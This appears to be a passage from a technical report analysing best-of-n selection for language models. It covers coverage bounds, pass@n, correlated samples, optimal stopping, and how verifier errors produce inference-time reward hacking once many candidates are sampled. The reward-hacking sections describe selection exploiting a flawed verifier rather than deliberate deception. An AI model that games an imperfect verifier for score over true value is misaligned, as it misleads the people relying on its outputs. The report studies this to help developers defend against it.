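The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The derivation doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds for every verifier. A verifier that ranks everything in S above everything else reaches the first bound exactly.

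Suppose one in 1,000 patches sampled from π₀ fixes a bug cleanly. Best-of-n then returns a clean fix at most 1.0% of the time with 10 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A 95% chance of sampling at least one clean fix requires 2,995 samples, or about 3/p for a small probability p of a clean fix per sample. The same bound limits how often the rule can choose a harmful action that π₀ rarely proposes.

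Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, express this limit with a "coverage coefficient". When a task has a single best answer, the coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of that answer under π₀. They prove that if n is no larger than the coefficient, best-of-n can fall short of the best answer by an amount that does not shrink toward zero, even as the verifier improves. This is because, by the formula above, if n = 1/p and p is small, all n draws miss with probability about 1/e, or 37%.

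### The winner's percentile

The score percentile t measures how good the chosen action typically is, which the bound on S does not, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is the fraction of draws from π₀ that score below a given candidate. We assume that ties never occur, which also means that the same action is never drawn twice. The percentile of one random draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of all draws fall in each tenth of the ranking.

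The winner's percentile is at most t only if all n candidates have percentiles of at most t. Each does so with probability t, and the draws are independent, so

P(winner's percentile ≤ t) = t^n

Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·t^(n−1). Its mean is the integral of t · n·t^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).

The percentile has density 1 everywhere under π₀, so the density ratio between best-of-n and π₀ is also n·t^(n−1). This ratio is largest at t = 1, where it equals n. Best-of-n therefore never makes an action more than n times as likely as π₀ does.

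*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for a finite number of actions with distinct scores. If F(a) is the probability that a draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n chooses a with probability F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n. The density ratio still can't exceed n, but for likely actions it can't get close to n. In the paper's simplest example, π₀ produces a good and a bad output with probability 1/2 each. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so its density ratio stays below 2 however large n is.

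They also prove that the best-of-n output scores higher on the verifier than a fresh draw from π₀ at most n/(n+1) of the time. Without ties, the probability is exactly n/(n+1), because the fresh draw is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 draws and so comes first with probability 1/(n+1).

| n | Mean percentile of the winner | Largest density ratio | Gain in mean percentile from one more sample | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 action is among the candidates |
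|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.0076 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 100 | 0.0001 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 63.2% |

Going from one sample to ten raises the mean percentile by 0.41, while the next 990 samples raise it by only 0.09. After n samples, one more adds 1/((n+1)(n+2)), so the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, use the fact that the kth sample beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k. In a run of 1,000 samples, the top candidate therefore changes only about six or seven times after the first draw.

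Utility can keep rising with n even when the mean percentile barely does. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected best score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.9 for n = 10, 5.2 for n = 100 and 7.5 for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about the same amount. If only the 1-in-1,000 action has any value, the last column of the table matters far more than the mean percentile.

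### Coverage in practice

Researchers can measure how often π₀ proposes a good action by sampling repeatedly on problems with known answers. The usual measure is pass@n, the fraction of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. Many papers call this figure "coverage", although it depends on n as well as on the probability that π₀ puts on correct answers. If one sample solves problem x with probability p(x), then, in the notation of *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) with n in place of k,

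pass@n = average over problems x of 1 − (1 − p(x))^n

Pass@n is the bound given above, with S as the set of correct answers. A perfect verifier would reach it, so it is the highest accuracy any selection rule can achieve.

The average success rate isn't enough to predict pass@n. Suppose each sample has a 0.5 chance of being correct on half the problems and a 0.001 chance on the other half. The average is about 0.25, and a problem with that success rate would have a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples. The actual pass@10 is about 50%, because extra samples rarely help on the hard half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when problems differ in difficulty, pass@n is always lower than the figure computed from the average.

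Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made repeated sampling a research topic of its own with *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues with one attempt, and solved 56% at least once in 250 attempts. For Gemma-2B, a small model, the share of competitive programming problems solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

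The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect saw less code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries at each, so no verifier could have picked a correct program from their samples. The probability of generating a correct program may still have been above zero, but if that probability were above 0.0003 on a given problem, 10,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

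Brown and colleagues also found that drawing more samples improved the proposals much more than the selection. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Later studies measured the same gap on agents and with better verifiers. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote ten candidate edits, each with a test script, for every issue in SWE-bench Verified. To choose an edit, they kept the three that passed the most scripts and had the model write further tests to separate them. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers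 per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. They compared a single highly ranked reward model with Weaver, their method, which combines up to 33 reward models and model judges, weighted by estimated accuracy. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed a public log of 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems, choosing by majority vote.

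| Study and selection rule | n | One sample | Selected | pass@n | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues, tests and model | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, one reward model | 100 | 68.4% | 72.7% | 91.9% | 18% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Bay and Yearick, majority vote | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |

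The last column shows the improvement over one sample as a fraction of the improvement a perfect verifier would bring. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between pass@n and the selected accuracy the "generation-verification gap". Their two rows use the same model and the same number of samples, so the 15-point difference between them comes only from the choice of verifier.

Pass@n can overstate how often π₀'s samples include a sound solution. Three of the four benchmarks that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used are multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses at random would almost always pick the right letter at least once in 100 tries. Such a guess counts as a success even if there is no sound solution for a better verifier to recognize. Patches and formal proofs are much harder to get right by luck. The models in the table date from 2024, so newer ones would score differently.

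Adding samples widens the gap if the verifier doesn't improve. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples on a set of hard problems raised the share with at least one correct answer from 60.32% to 68.93%. The accuracy of the answers chosen with a learned verifier rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median best-of-n accuracy curve comes within about 3 points of its highest value by n = 10.

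Training can change the ceiling too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, if a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, its average pass@1 is 16% and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%. Training that improves a model's single attempts can therefore make it a worse source of proposals for best-of-n when n is large.

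### Similar and correlated samples

A set of n candidates may contain far fewer than n different options. This can happen because π₀ concentrates on a few actions. If 90% of its probability is on a single patch, on average only one of ten independent samples is something else. In 35% of runs, all ten are the same patch, so the argmax can only return that patch.

Bay and Yearick measure concentration by the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², where the sum runs over all distinct answers a. This equals k if k answers are equally likely, and is close to 1 if one answer dominates. In their log of 256 samples per problem, the median was about 13. They argue that a majority vote gains little from drawing many more samples than this number, because the most common answer is clear by then. Best-of-n can still benefit from more samples, because a rare answer can win on its score.

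Researchers disagree about how concentrated language models' answers are on open-ended tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports heavy repetition within and across models. In its best-known example, 25 models, asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time, gave answers that fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and labeled what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. Less common images included pickpockets and glaciers. Their measure of diversity, an entropy-based version of the effective number, was 6.23. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that used only one, the effective number was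 1.86, and 85.1% chose the river.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accept that the answers are concentrated but reject the description of them as two clusters. This matters for best-of-n because the rare options exist and more sampling can find them. If rivers made up 85.1% of a single model's answers, ten samples would all be rivers 20% of the time, and 50 samples almost never. Time was also one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity, which in this report's terms means replacing π₀ with a broader distribution.

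Samples can also be correlated, which is a separate problem. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. It never exceeds 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 even a million samples are worth no more than ten. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the formula to majority voting, and *UpSkill* (2026) suggests a similar discount for repeated attempts, on the ground that identical prompts can yield strongly correlated outputs.

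The formula is easy to misapply to best-of-n. When a program draws each sample separately from one fixed prompt, the draws are independent by construction, however similar they look. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems and estimated the remaining correlation at 0.0007. They found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in data pooled over a whole benchmark, but these arise because some problems are harder than others. Such correlations limit how precisely repeated samples measure a model's average accuracy, but they don't affect how many samples it takes to find a good answer to one problem.

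Candidates are correlated when they share an earlier random step. Suppose an agent writes a plan that is sound half the time, then a patch that works half the time if the plan is sound and never if it isn't. One attempt succeeds 25% of the time. If ten attempts each start with their own plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. If all ten share one plan, the chance is just under 50%, because they all fail when the plan is unsound.

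Ehrlich and colleagues accepted some of this risk to save money. Their agent searched each codebase for relevant files once and reused the result for all ten candidate edits. The search found every file that the official fix changed for 92.6% of the issues. For the other 7.4%, all ten candidates started without the same needed file or files.

The bound np holds for any sampling scheme in which each draw has probability p of landing in S, even if the draws aren't independent. The tighter bound 1 − (1 − p)^n also holds when the candidates share a plan, but a program can exceed it by deliberately making the candidates different. For example, suppose π₀ has two equally likely actions. Two independent draws include a given action 75% of the time, but if the program never draws the same action twice, two draws always include both.

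### Changing the proposals

A developer who needs an action that π₀ rarely produces can get candidates from other sources. Ehrlich and colleagues added edits from the four systems then at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to their own ten edits. This raised the share of issues with at least one correct edit from 69.8% to 80.8%, and the share solved after selection from 57.4% to 66.2%. The best of the four systems had solved 62.8% alone.

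Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, change the proposals during the search. When a candidate's score reaches a threshold, their program adds it to the prompt, so later samples are conditioned on high-scoring examples. They analyze a model whose training data mixes several styles of answering. Suppose there are ten equally common styles, and only one produces the best answer, with probability 0.05. Under the original prompt, that answer has probability 0.005 and takes 200 samples on average to find. If the examples in the prompt reveal the right style, it takes about 20.

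They prove that under these assumptions a sequential method can need fewer samples than any method that draws every candidate from the original prompt. They also report better results on several benchmarks for the same computing budget. The cap of n on the density ratio doesn't apply to sequential methods, because their later candidates no longer come from π₀.

### How many samples to draw

Choosing n is itself a decision with costs and benefits, because every sample takes computing time and money. Ehrlich and colleagues spent about $2,292 on the 500 issues. About $1,806 of that went on writing the candidate edits and their tests, which works out to 36 cents per candidate. If a fixed bug is worth $50, a tenth candidate pays for itself only if it raises the chance of submitting a correct fix by at least 0.7 percentage points.

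A simple case shows how to make it. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and measure utility correctly, and each sample costs 0.01 in the same units. With uniform scores, the score equals the percentile, so the winner's average score is n/(n+1) and the expected net value is

n/(n+1) − 0.01n

Going from n to n + 1 samples adds 1/((n+1)(n+2)) to the first term. The ninth sample adds 1/90 ≈ 0.011, which is more than the 0.01 subtracted for each sample, and the tenth adds 1/110 ≈ 0.009, which is less. The best fixed n is therefore 9, with a net value of 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. Subtracting less per sample makes the best n larger, but n grows only with roughly the square root of the reduction. If the amount is a hundred times smaller, the best n is 99.

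The economist George Stigler analyzed this kind of choice in *The Economics of Information* (1961), where a buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask for a price, then buys from the cheapest. But a buyer who hears an excellent price from the first seller has little reason to visit the others. In 1979, Martin Weitzman solved the problem of when to stop, using a model he called Pandora's box. Each box contains a prize of unknown value and costs something to open, and the searcher may stop at any time and keep the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies his solution to language models by treating each sample as a box.

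For an unlimited supply of identical boxes, the solution is a fixed threshold τ. It is the score at which the expected improvement from one more sample just equals the cost c:

E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

where v is the score of a new sample. Below τ another draw is worth its price, and above τ it isn't. With uniform scores, a new sample beats τ by an average of (1 − τ)²/2, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives 1 − τ = √0.02 ≈ 0.141, so τ ≈ 0.859.

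A sample exceeds τ with probability 0.141, so the program draws 1/0.141 ≈ 7.07 samples on average, at an expected cost of 0.071. The accepted score is uniform between 0.859 and 1, with an average of 0.929. The rule's net value is therefore 0.929 − 0.071 ≈ 0.859, the same as the threshold. They are equal because τ is defined so that the average amount by which an accepted score exceeds τ, times the probability of acceptance, equals c. Dividing c by that probability gives the expected cost of sampling, so the average excess equals this cost and subtracting it leaves τ.

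Stopping at the threshold beats the best fixed n by about 0.049, with fewer samples and a higher average score. The fixed rule can draw too many samples or too few. If the first sample scores 0.97, the program still draws eight more, for a deduction of 0.08, though they raise the expected best score by only 0.003. In about a quarter of runs, all nine scores are below 0.859, and the program stops even though another sample would raise the expected best score by more than the deduction for drawing it.

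Weitzman's solution also covers boxes of different kinds. The searcher computes a threshold for each box and opens the one with the highest threshold first. This can favor a source whose average output is poor if it produces excellent outputs often enough. Suppose a second model produces an action worth 1 with probability 0.1 and worth 0 otherwise, with the same 0.01 deducted per sample. Its average is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the uniform source. But its threshold solves 0.1 × (1 − τ) = 0.01, so τ = 0.9, and drawing from it until a success nets 0.9 on average, compared with 0.859 for the uniform source.

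### Optimal stopping with real models

A program that samples from a language model doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance, so it can't compute τ exactly. Kalayci and colleagues have it estimate τ from the scores seen so far, with a margin for uncertainty, and stop when the best score exceeds the upper end of the estimate. The margin is wide at first, which keeps the program from stopping too early, and narrows as samples come in. No such method can work well for every distribution, because an outcome that hasn't yet appeared could be rare and enormously valuable. Kalayci and colleagues therefore assume that the scores belong to a known family of distributions.

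Reward models add another difficulty because a score that is excellent for one prompt may be ordinary for another. Kalayci and colleagues take the 99th percentile of the scores for a given prompt as a benchmark and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each score into a chance of acceptance relative to it. On two datasets of user requests, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, their method reached the same average reward as best-of-n with a fixed n while drawing 15–35% fewer samples. This comparison is based on reward scores, so it doesn't show that users would find the responses equally good.

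Like any threshold, τ depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the verifier in the uniform example outputs the square of each utility. Best-of-n with nine samples makes the same choices as before, but a threshold computed from the squared scores makes the program keep sampling until it finds a utility of at least 0.896 instead of 0.859, which takes 9.6 samples on average instead of 7.1. To compare an improvement with the cost of another sample, the program needs scores whose differences are meaningful and in the same units as that cost.

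A developer can instead choose n from a measured curve of accuracy against n. Picking the highest point on a noisy curve is a kind of best-of-n, so the measured accuracy at that point tends to be too high. Sarkar and Baichoo show that guarding against this error requires an error band that covers the whole curve at once. If the band extends a distance ε above and below its center line, choosing the n that maximizes the center line minus cost loses at most 2ε compared with the best n. Such bands require many sampled answers. For 100 questions and every n up to 64, a standard design needs 192,000 to get within about 3 points, and their more efficient method used 79,133.

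Using one n for all tasks is also a compromise. Suppose the verifier is perfect, a success adds 1 to utility and each sample subtracts 0.01. The best fixed n is 2 if one sample solves the task with probability 0.9, and 22 if that probability is 0.1. If it is below 0.01, even the first sample subtracts more than it is expected to add, so the best n is 0. The best n therefore rises with difficulty only up to a point, and an agent that doesn't know the difficulty has to infer it from the samples it has already drawn.

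### A fixed n as a decision

Once utility accounts for the resources sampling uses, drawing another candidate is an action with its own expected utility. The argmax is taken only after sampling ends, so it can't determine whether to draw another candidate. With accurate scores, best-of-n still picks the best of the sampled candidates, but the whole procedure maximizes expected utility only if n was also the right choice.

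Fixing n in advance can be right when the program must choose it before seeing any scores. Nine coding agents running in parallel finish in about the time of one, while a sequential search that draws seven candidates on average takes about seven times as long. If that delay reduces utility by more than 0.049, the fixed rule with n = 9 is better. When delay matters little and scores arrive one at a time, a fixed-n argmax does not maximize expected utility over both how many candidates to draw and which one to select, even with a perfect verifier. It only selects among the n candidates, and leaves whoever sets n to weigh the benefit of more candidates against the time and computation they take.

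## What happens when the verifier is wrong?

When the verifier's scores are inaccurate, drawing another candidate can lower the expected utility of the action the program picks, because a candidate can win either by being good or by having a score that is too high. The more candidates the program draws, the more likely it is to draw one that the verifier overrates. With accurate scores, another candidate takes more computing time but never lowers the expected utility.

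### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler study a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is too high on average. Suppose every option has a true value of 0, and each estimate contains a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with 10, and 3.24 with 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item's value the most.

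An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. Suppose the true utilities of candidates from π₀ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and each score is the true utility plus an independent normal error with variance w. Given a score s, the expected true utility is

E[U | s] = s · v / (v + w)

The fraction is less than 1, so it shrinks the score toward the average of 0. If w is the same for every candidate, shrinking preserves the order of the scores, and best-of-n picks the right candidate while overstating its value. If w differs between candidates, the order can change. In this example v is 1:

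| | Score | Standard deviation of the error | v / (v + w) | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The argmax picks B, but A is better. B's high score is weak evidence because scores for candidates like B are often far off.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as evidence and choose the option with the highest posterior expectation, meaning its expected value given the estimates and everything else the decision maker knows. This maximizes expected utility by definition. It also removes the systematic disappointment, because the scores determine the choice, and the expected true utility of that choice given the scores equals its posterior expectation. The calculation requires a prior distribution of utilities and the typical size of each error, and most verifiers output neither.

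A perfectly trained verifier wouldn't need the correction. If candidates from π₀ with any given score are worth that score on average, then a winner with a score of 0.8 is also worth 0.8 on average, because the draws are independent and the losing candidates' scores carry no information about the winner's utility. But real verifiers are trained mostly on ordinary candidates, while best-of-n with a large n picks from the extreme top of the scores.

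Let g(t) be the average true utility of candidates at score percentile t. The density of the winner's percentile is n·t^(n−1), so the expected true utility of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ g(t) · n·t^(n−1) dt, from t = 0 to 1

As n grows, the density concentrates near t = 1, so V(n) approaches the average true utility of the highest-scoring candidates. More samples always raise V(n) if g rises all the way to t = 1, even if the scores are inflated, but they eventually lower it if g falls near t = 1.

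### A verifier that fails only at the top

Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates from π₀ is worthless, but the verifier scores it above all the others. The verifier ranks the remaining candidates correctly, and each of them is worth its percentile among them. With probability 0.999^n, the candidate set contains no worthless candidate, and the winner is then worth n/(n+1) on average. Otherwise a worthless candidate wins. The expected true utility is therefore

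0.999^n · n/(n+1)

| n | Chance that a worthless candidate wins | Average value of the winner otherwise | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.909 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.969 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 25.9% | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.999 | 0.37 |

Expected utility peaks near n = 31. At n = 1,000, the rule does worse than a single random draw, even though the winner's score percentile has kept rising. Reward hacking is this fall in true utility as stronger selection raises the score. Random sampling and an argmax are enough to cause it, without any attempt by the language model to fool the verifier.

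If a fraction δ of candidates is worthless in this way, expected utility is roughly 1 − 1/n − δn for moderate n. The best n is near 1/√δ, where expected utility falls short of 1 by about 2√δ. If only one candidate in a million were worthless, the best n would rise to about 1,000 and expected utility to 0.998.

This verifier's flaw is hard to detect with ordinary tests. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because it errs only on pairs that include a worthless candidate. A test set of 500 random candidates has a 61% chance of containing no worthless candidates.

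The flaw matters more when the failure is harmful. If the top-scoring candidates corrupt data and have a utility of −20, the best n falls from 31 to 6, where expected utility is 0.73. At n = 1,000, expected utility is −12.3.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the point after which stronger selection lowers true reward the "hacking threshold", which is n = 31 in the example. They set the derivative of V(n) to zero to obtain a condition for it:

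∫ g(t) · (1 + n·ln t) · t^(n−1) dt = 0

Their procedure, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. Calibration requires a sample of candidates with both scores and true rewards. The true rewards might come from people or from a verifier that is too expensive for everyday use. After calibration, HedgeTune needs only the ordinary verifier's scores.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that V(n) changes direction at most once. As n grows, true reward could therefore always rise, always fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees accuracy rise and then start to fall can stop trying larger values of n.

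The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose a candidate's true reward is 1 if its score percentile is between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. Then V(n) rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 near n = 460, and rises again to above 0.99 by n = 50,000.

The conclusion does hold if g itself turns at most once. Suppose g rises up to a percentile t₀ and falls after it. Integrating by parts gives the slope of V(n):

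V′(n) = ∫ g′(t) · t^n · |ln t| dt

Dividing by t₀^n doesn't change the sign of the slope, but replaces t^n with (t/t₀)^n. As n grows, this factor shrinks for t below t₀, where g rises, and grows for t above t₀, where g falls. The negative part of the slope therefore grows relative to the positive part, so the slope can change sign only once, from positive to negative. This covers the usual case of a verifier that is informative for most candidates but misleading for the highest-scoring ones.

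Calibration is hardest at the highest scores, where best-of-n makes its selection. Checking whether n = 1,000 is too large requires true rewards for candidates in about the top 0.1% of scores, which a small random sample will rarely include. The point at which n becomes too large also differs between tasks, so a single n chosen for average performance will be too large for some tasks and too small for others.

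### Verifiers that only accept or reject

A pass/fail verifier gives all accepted candidates the same score, so its errors cap accuracy instead of making it fall as more candidates are sampled. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts on average 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. If a program resamples until the verifier accepts a candidate, that candidate is therefore correct 18/26 = 69% of the time. Raising the limit on samples makes the program more likely to find an accepted candidate, but doesn't make that candidate more likely to be correct.

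The ceiling depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts wrong candidates. Accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling only to 71%, while cutting the acceptance rate for wrong candidates from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%. Adding a second test with the same error rates and requiring candidates to pass both would raise it to 95% if the tests' errors were independent, but repeating the same test would not raise it at all.

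The ceiling also depends on π₀, the share of candidates that are correct. If π₀ is only 2%, the original verifier's ceiling is 16%. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue on this basis that resampling can't always make up for a weak model. On the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, they found that models with lower single-attempt accuracy also produced more false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests). Even unlimited resampling could not bring such a model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

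When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, more samples can lower expected utility even with a pass/fail verifier. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.5 probability that each sample is correct, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.02. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The same verifier's accepted answers are right 90% of the time on easy tasks but only 16% on hard ones. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted answer within a few samples, so further sampling mostly adds wrong answers to hard tasks. The best limit is three samples per task, which gives an average utility of 0.24, compared with 0.06 with no limit. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of samples can be below 10 under realistic assumptions.

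### How much error any rule must tolerate

The examples above assume particular errors, but a developer often knows only how large a verifier's error is on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a selection rule can guarantee in that case. They use the following quantities:

- r(a) is the true reward of an action, between 0 and a maximum R.
- ε² is the verifier's mean squared error, the average of (s(a) − r(a))² over draws from π₀.
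- π\* is a comparator, a good policy that the rule tries to match.
- C is the coverage coefficient, which for any comparator is the average density ratio π\*(a)/π₀(a) under π\*.
- Regret is the average true reward of π\* minus that of the rule.

Coverage matters because the verifier can be accurate on average under π₀ but inaccurate on the actions that π\* takes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how inaccurate:

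average of |s(a) − r(a)| under π\* ≤ √(C · ε²)

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can avoid regret of this size in the worst case, even with unlimited sampling. For any rule and any C of at least 16 that π₀ allows, there are true rewards and verifier scores with mean squared error ε² for which regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). For example, suppose the verifier gives every action the same score, but the actions in a set with probability p are better than the rest by Δ. The mean squared error is then p·Δ². A policy that draws only from this set has C = 1/p, so √(C·ε²) = Δ. Because the scores don't identify the set, any rule loses most of Δ.

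For best-of-n, they prove an upper bound with two terms, where L stands for log(R/ε) and the bound leaves out constant factors:

regret ≲ R·C·L / n + √(n · ε²)

The first term accounts for drawing too few candidates to match π\* and shrinks as n grows. The second accounts for the verifier's errors and grows with n. This second term follows from the same inequality as before, because best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n and therefore a coverage coefficient of at most n. The bound applies once n exceeds a constant times C·L.

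Balancing the two terms gives a best n of about (R·C·L/ε)^(2/3) and a regret of about (R·C·ε²·L)^(1/3). For small errors, this is worse than the lower bound for all rules. Leaving out constants and logarithms, take R = 1 and C = 10:

| ε | Best n | Regret of best-of-n | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 464 | 0.022 | 0.0032 |

If the verifier's error falls tenfold, the lower bound also falls tenfold, but the regret of best-of-n falls only by a factor of 4.6.

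Huang and colleagues also prove that a better analysis can't close this gap. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-n is at least √(n·ε²) in some cases with good coverage, and for every n there is a case where it is at least ε^(2/3).

These are worst cases for a given mean squared error. The most damaging error at a particular n affects about one candidate in n and overstates its value by about ε·√n. In the example with worthless candidates, ε² is about 0.001, so the second term at n = 31 is √0.031 ≈ 0.18, while the actual loss from the verifier's mistakes is about 0.03. A developer can't use the bound to find the best n, but it shows that a small average error doesn't make a large n safe.

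Best-of-n does much better when the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not just its average. With n tuned to the largest ratio, regret again shrinks in proportion to ε. This result applies to tasks where answers are either right or wrong. If a fraction p of candidates is correct and π\* draws from the correct ones in proportion to π₀, the density ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, so the largest ratio equals the average.

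### A pessimistic alternative

In best-of-n, n determines both how widely the program searches and how strongly it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to sample actions from

π(a) = π₀(a) · max(0, (s(a) − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, and the program computes the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions that score below λ get probability zero. Above λ, the density ratio rises linearly with the score, so an action with a very high score can't receive an unlimited share of the probability.

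This distribution maximizes the average score minus β·(C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is its own average density ratio. The penalty therefore limits C′, which determines how much the verifier's errors can matter. The approach is pessimistic because it discounts high scores that a rule could obtain only by moving far from π₀.

The program first draws n candidates and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds λ, and returns the first one it accepts. Once n is large enough for this sampling to work, the method guarantees

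regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

Setting β to about ε/√C makes all three terms about the same size, and the resulting guarantee matches the lower bound for any rule up to a constant. The guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. True reward may still fall, but not below the guaranteed level.

The method needs about R·√C/ε samples for its best guarantee, and any rule with such a guarantee needs at least about 1/ε. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so in practice they have to tune it. With a well-tuned β, the method can match the lower bound, which best-of-n cannot do even when C and ε are known exactly.

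### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block come to a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. As the section on expected utility described, they measure success by win rate against fresh draws from π₀ and the verifier's quality by its pairwise error, here written ε_p. They prove that the regret in win rate is, up to a constant factor, at most

n · ε_p · log(1/ε_p) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_p)

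E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times π₀'s. It is zero if the comparator never makes an action more than M times as likely as π₀ does. A lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no rule that relies on sampling and scoring can do better than the smallest possible value of M·ε_p + E_M, up to a constant. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n therefore performs as well as any such rule in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

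A large n can still hurt because the first term grows with n. This growth again comes from the density ratio, since best-of-n can make a mistaken comparison up to n times as likely to matter as it is among ordinary candidates.

The two papers' results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other concerns utility. Suppose one action is worth 1 and beats 99% of draws from π₀, while another is worth 100 and beats 99.9% of them. Choosing the worse action lowers the win rate by only 0.9 percentage points but lowers utility by 99. The hard cases in Huang and colleagues' proofs involve rare actions with unusual rewards, and mistakes about such actions barely affect the win rate.

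The two papers also measure the verifier's error differently, one by mean squared error and the other by pairwise error. Rescaling the scores changes the mean squared error but not the pairwise error, and a verifier with a tiny mean squared error can still rank many pairs of candidates wrongly when their values are nearly equal. A verifier can therefore meet one paper's assumption and fail the other's.

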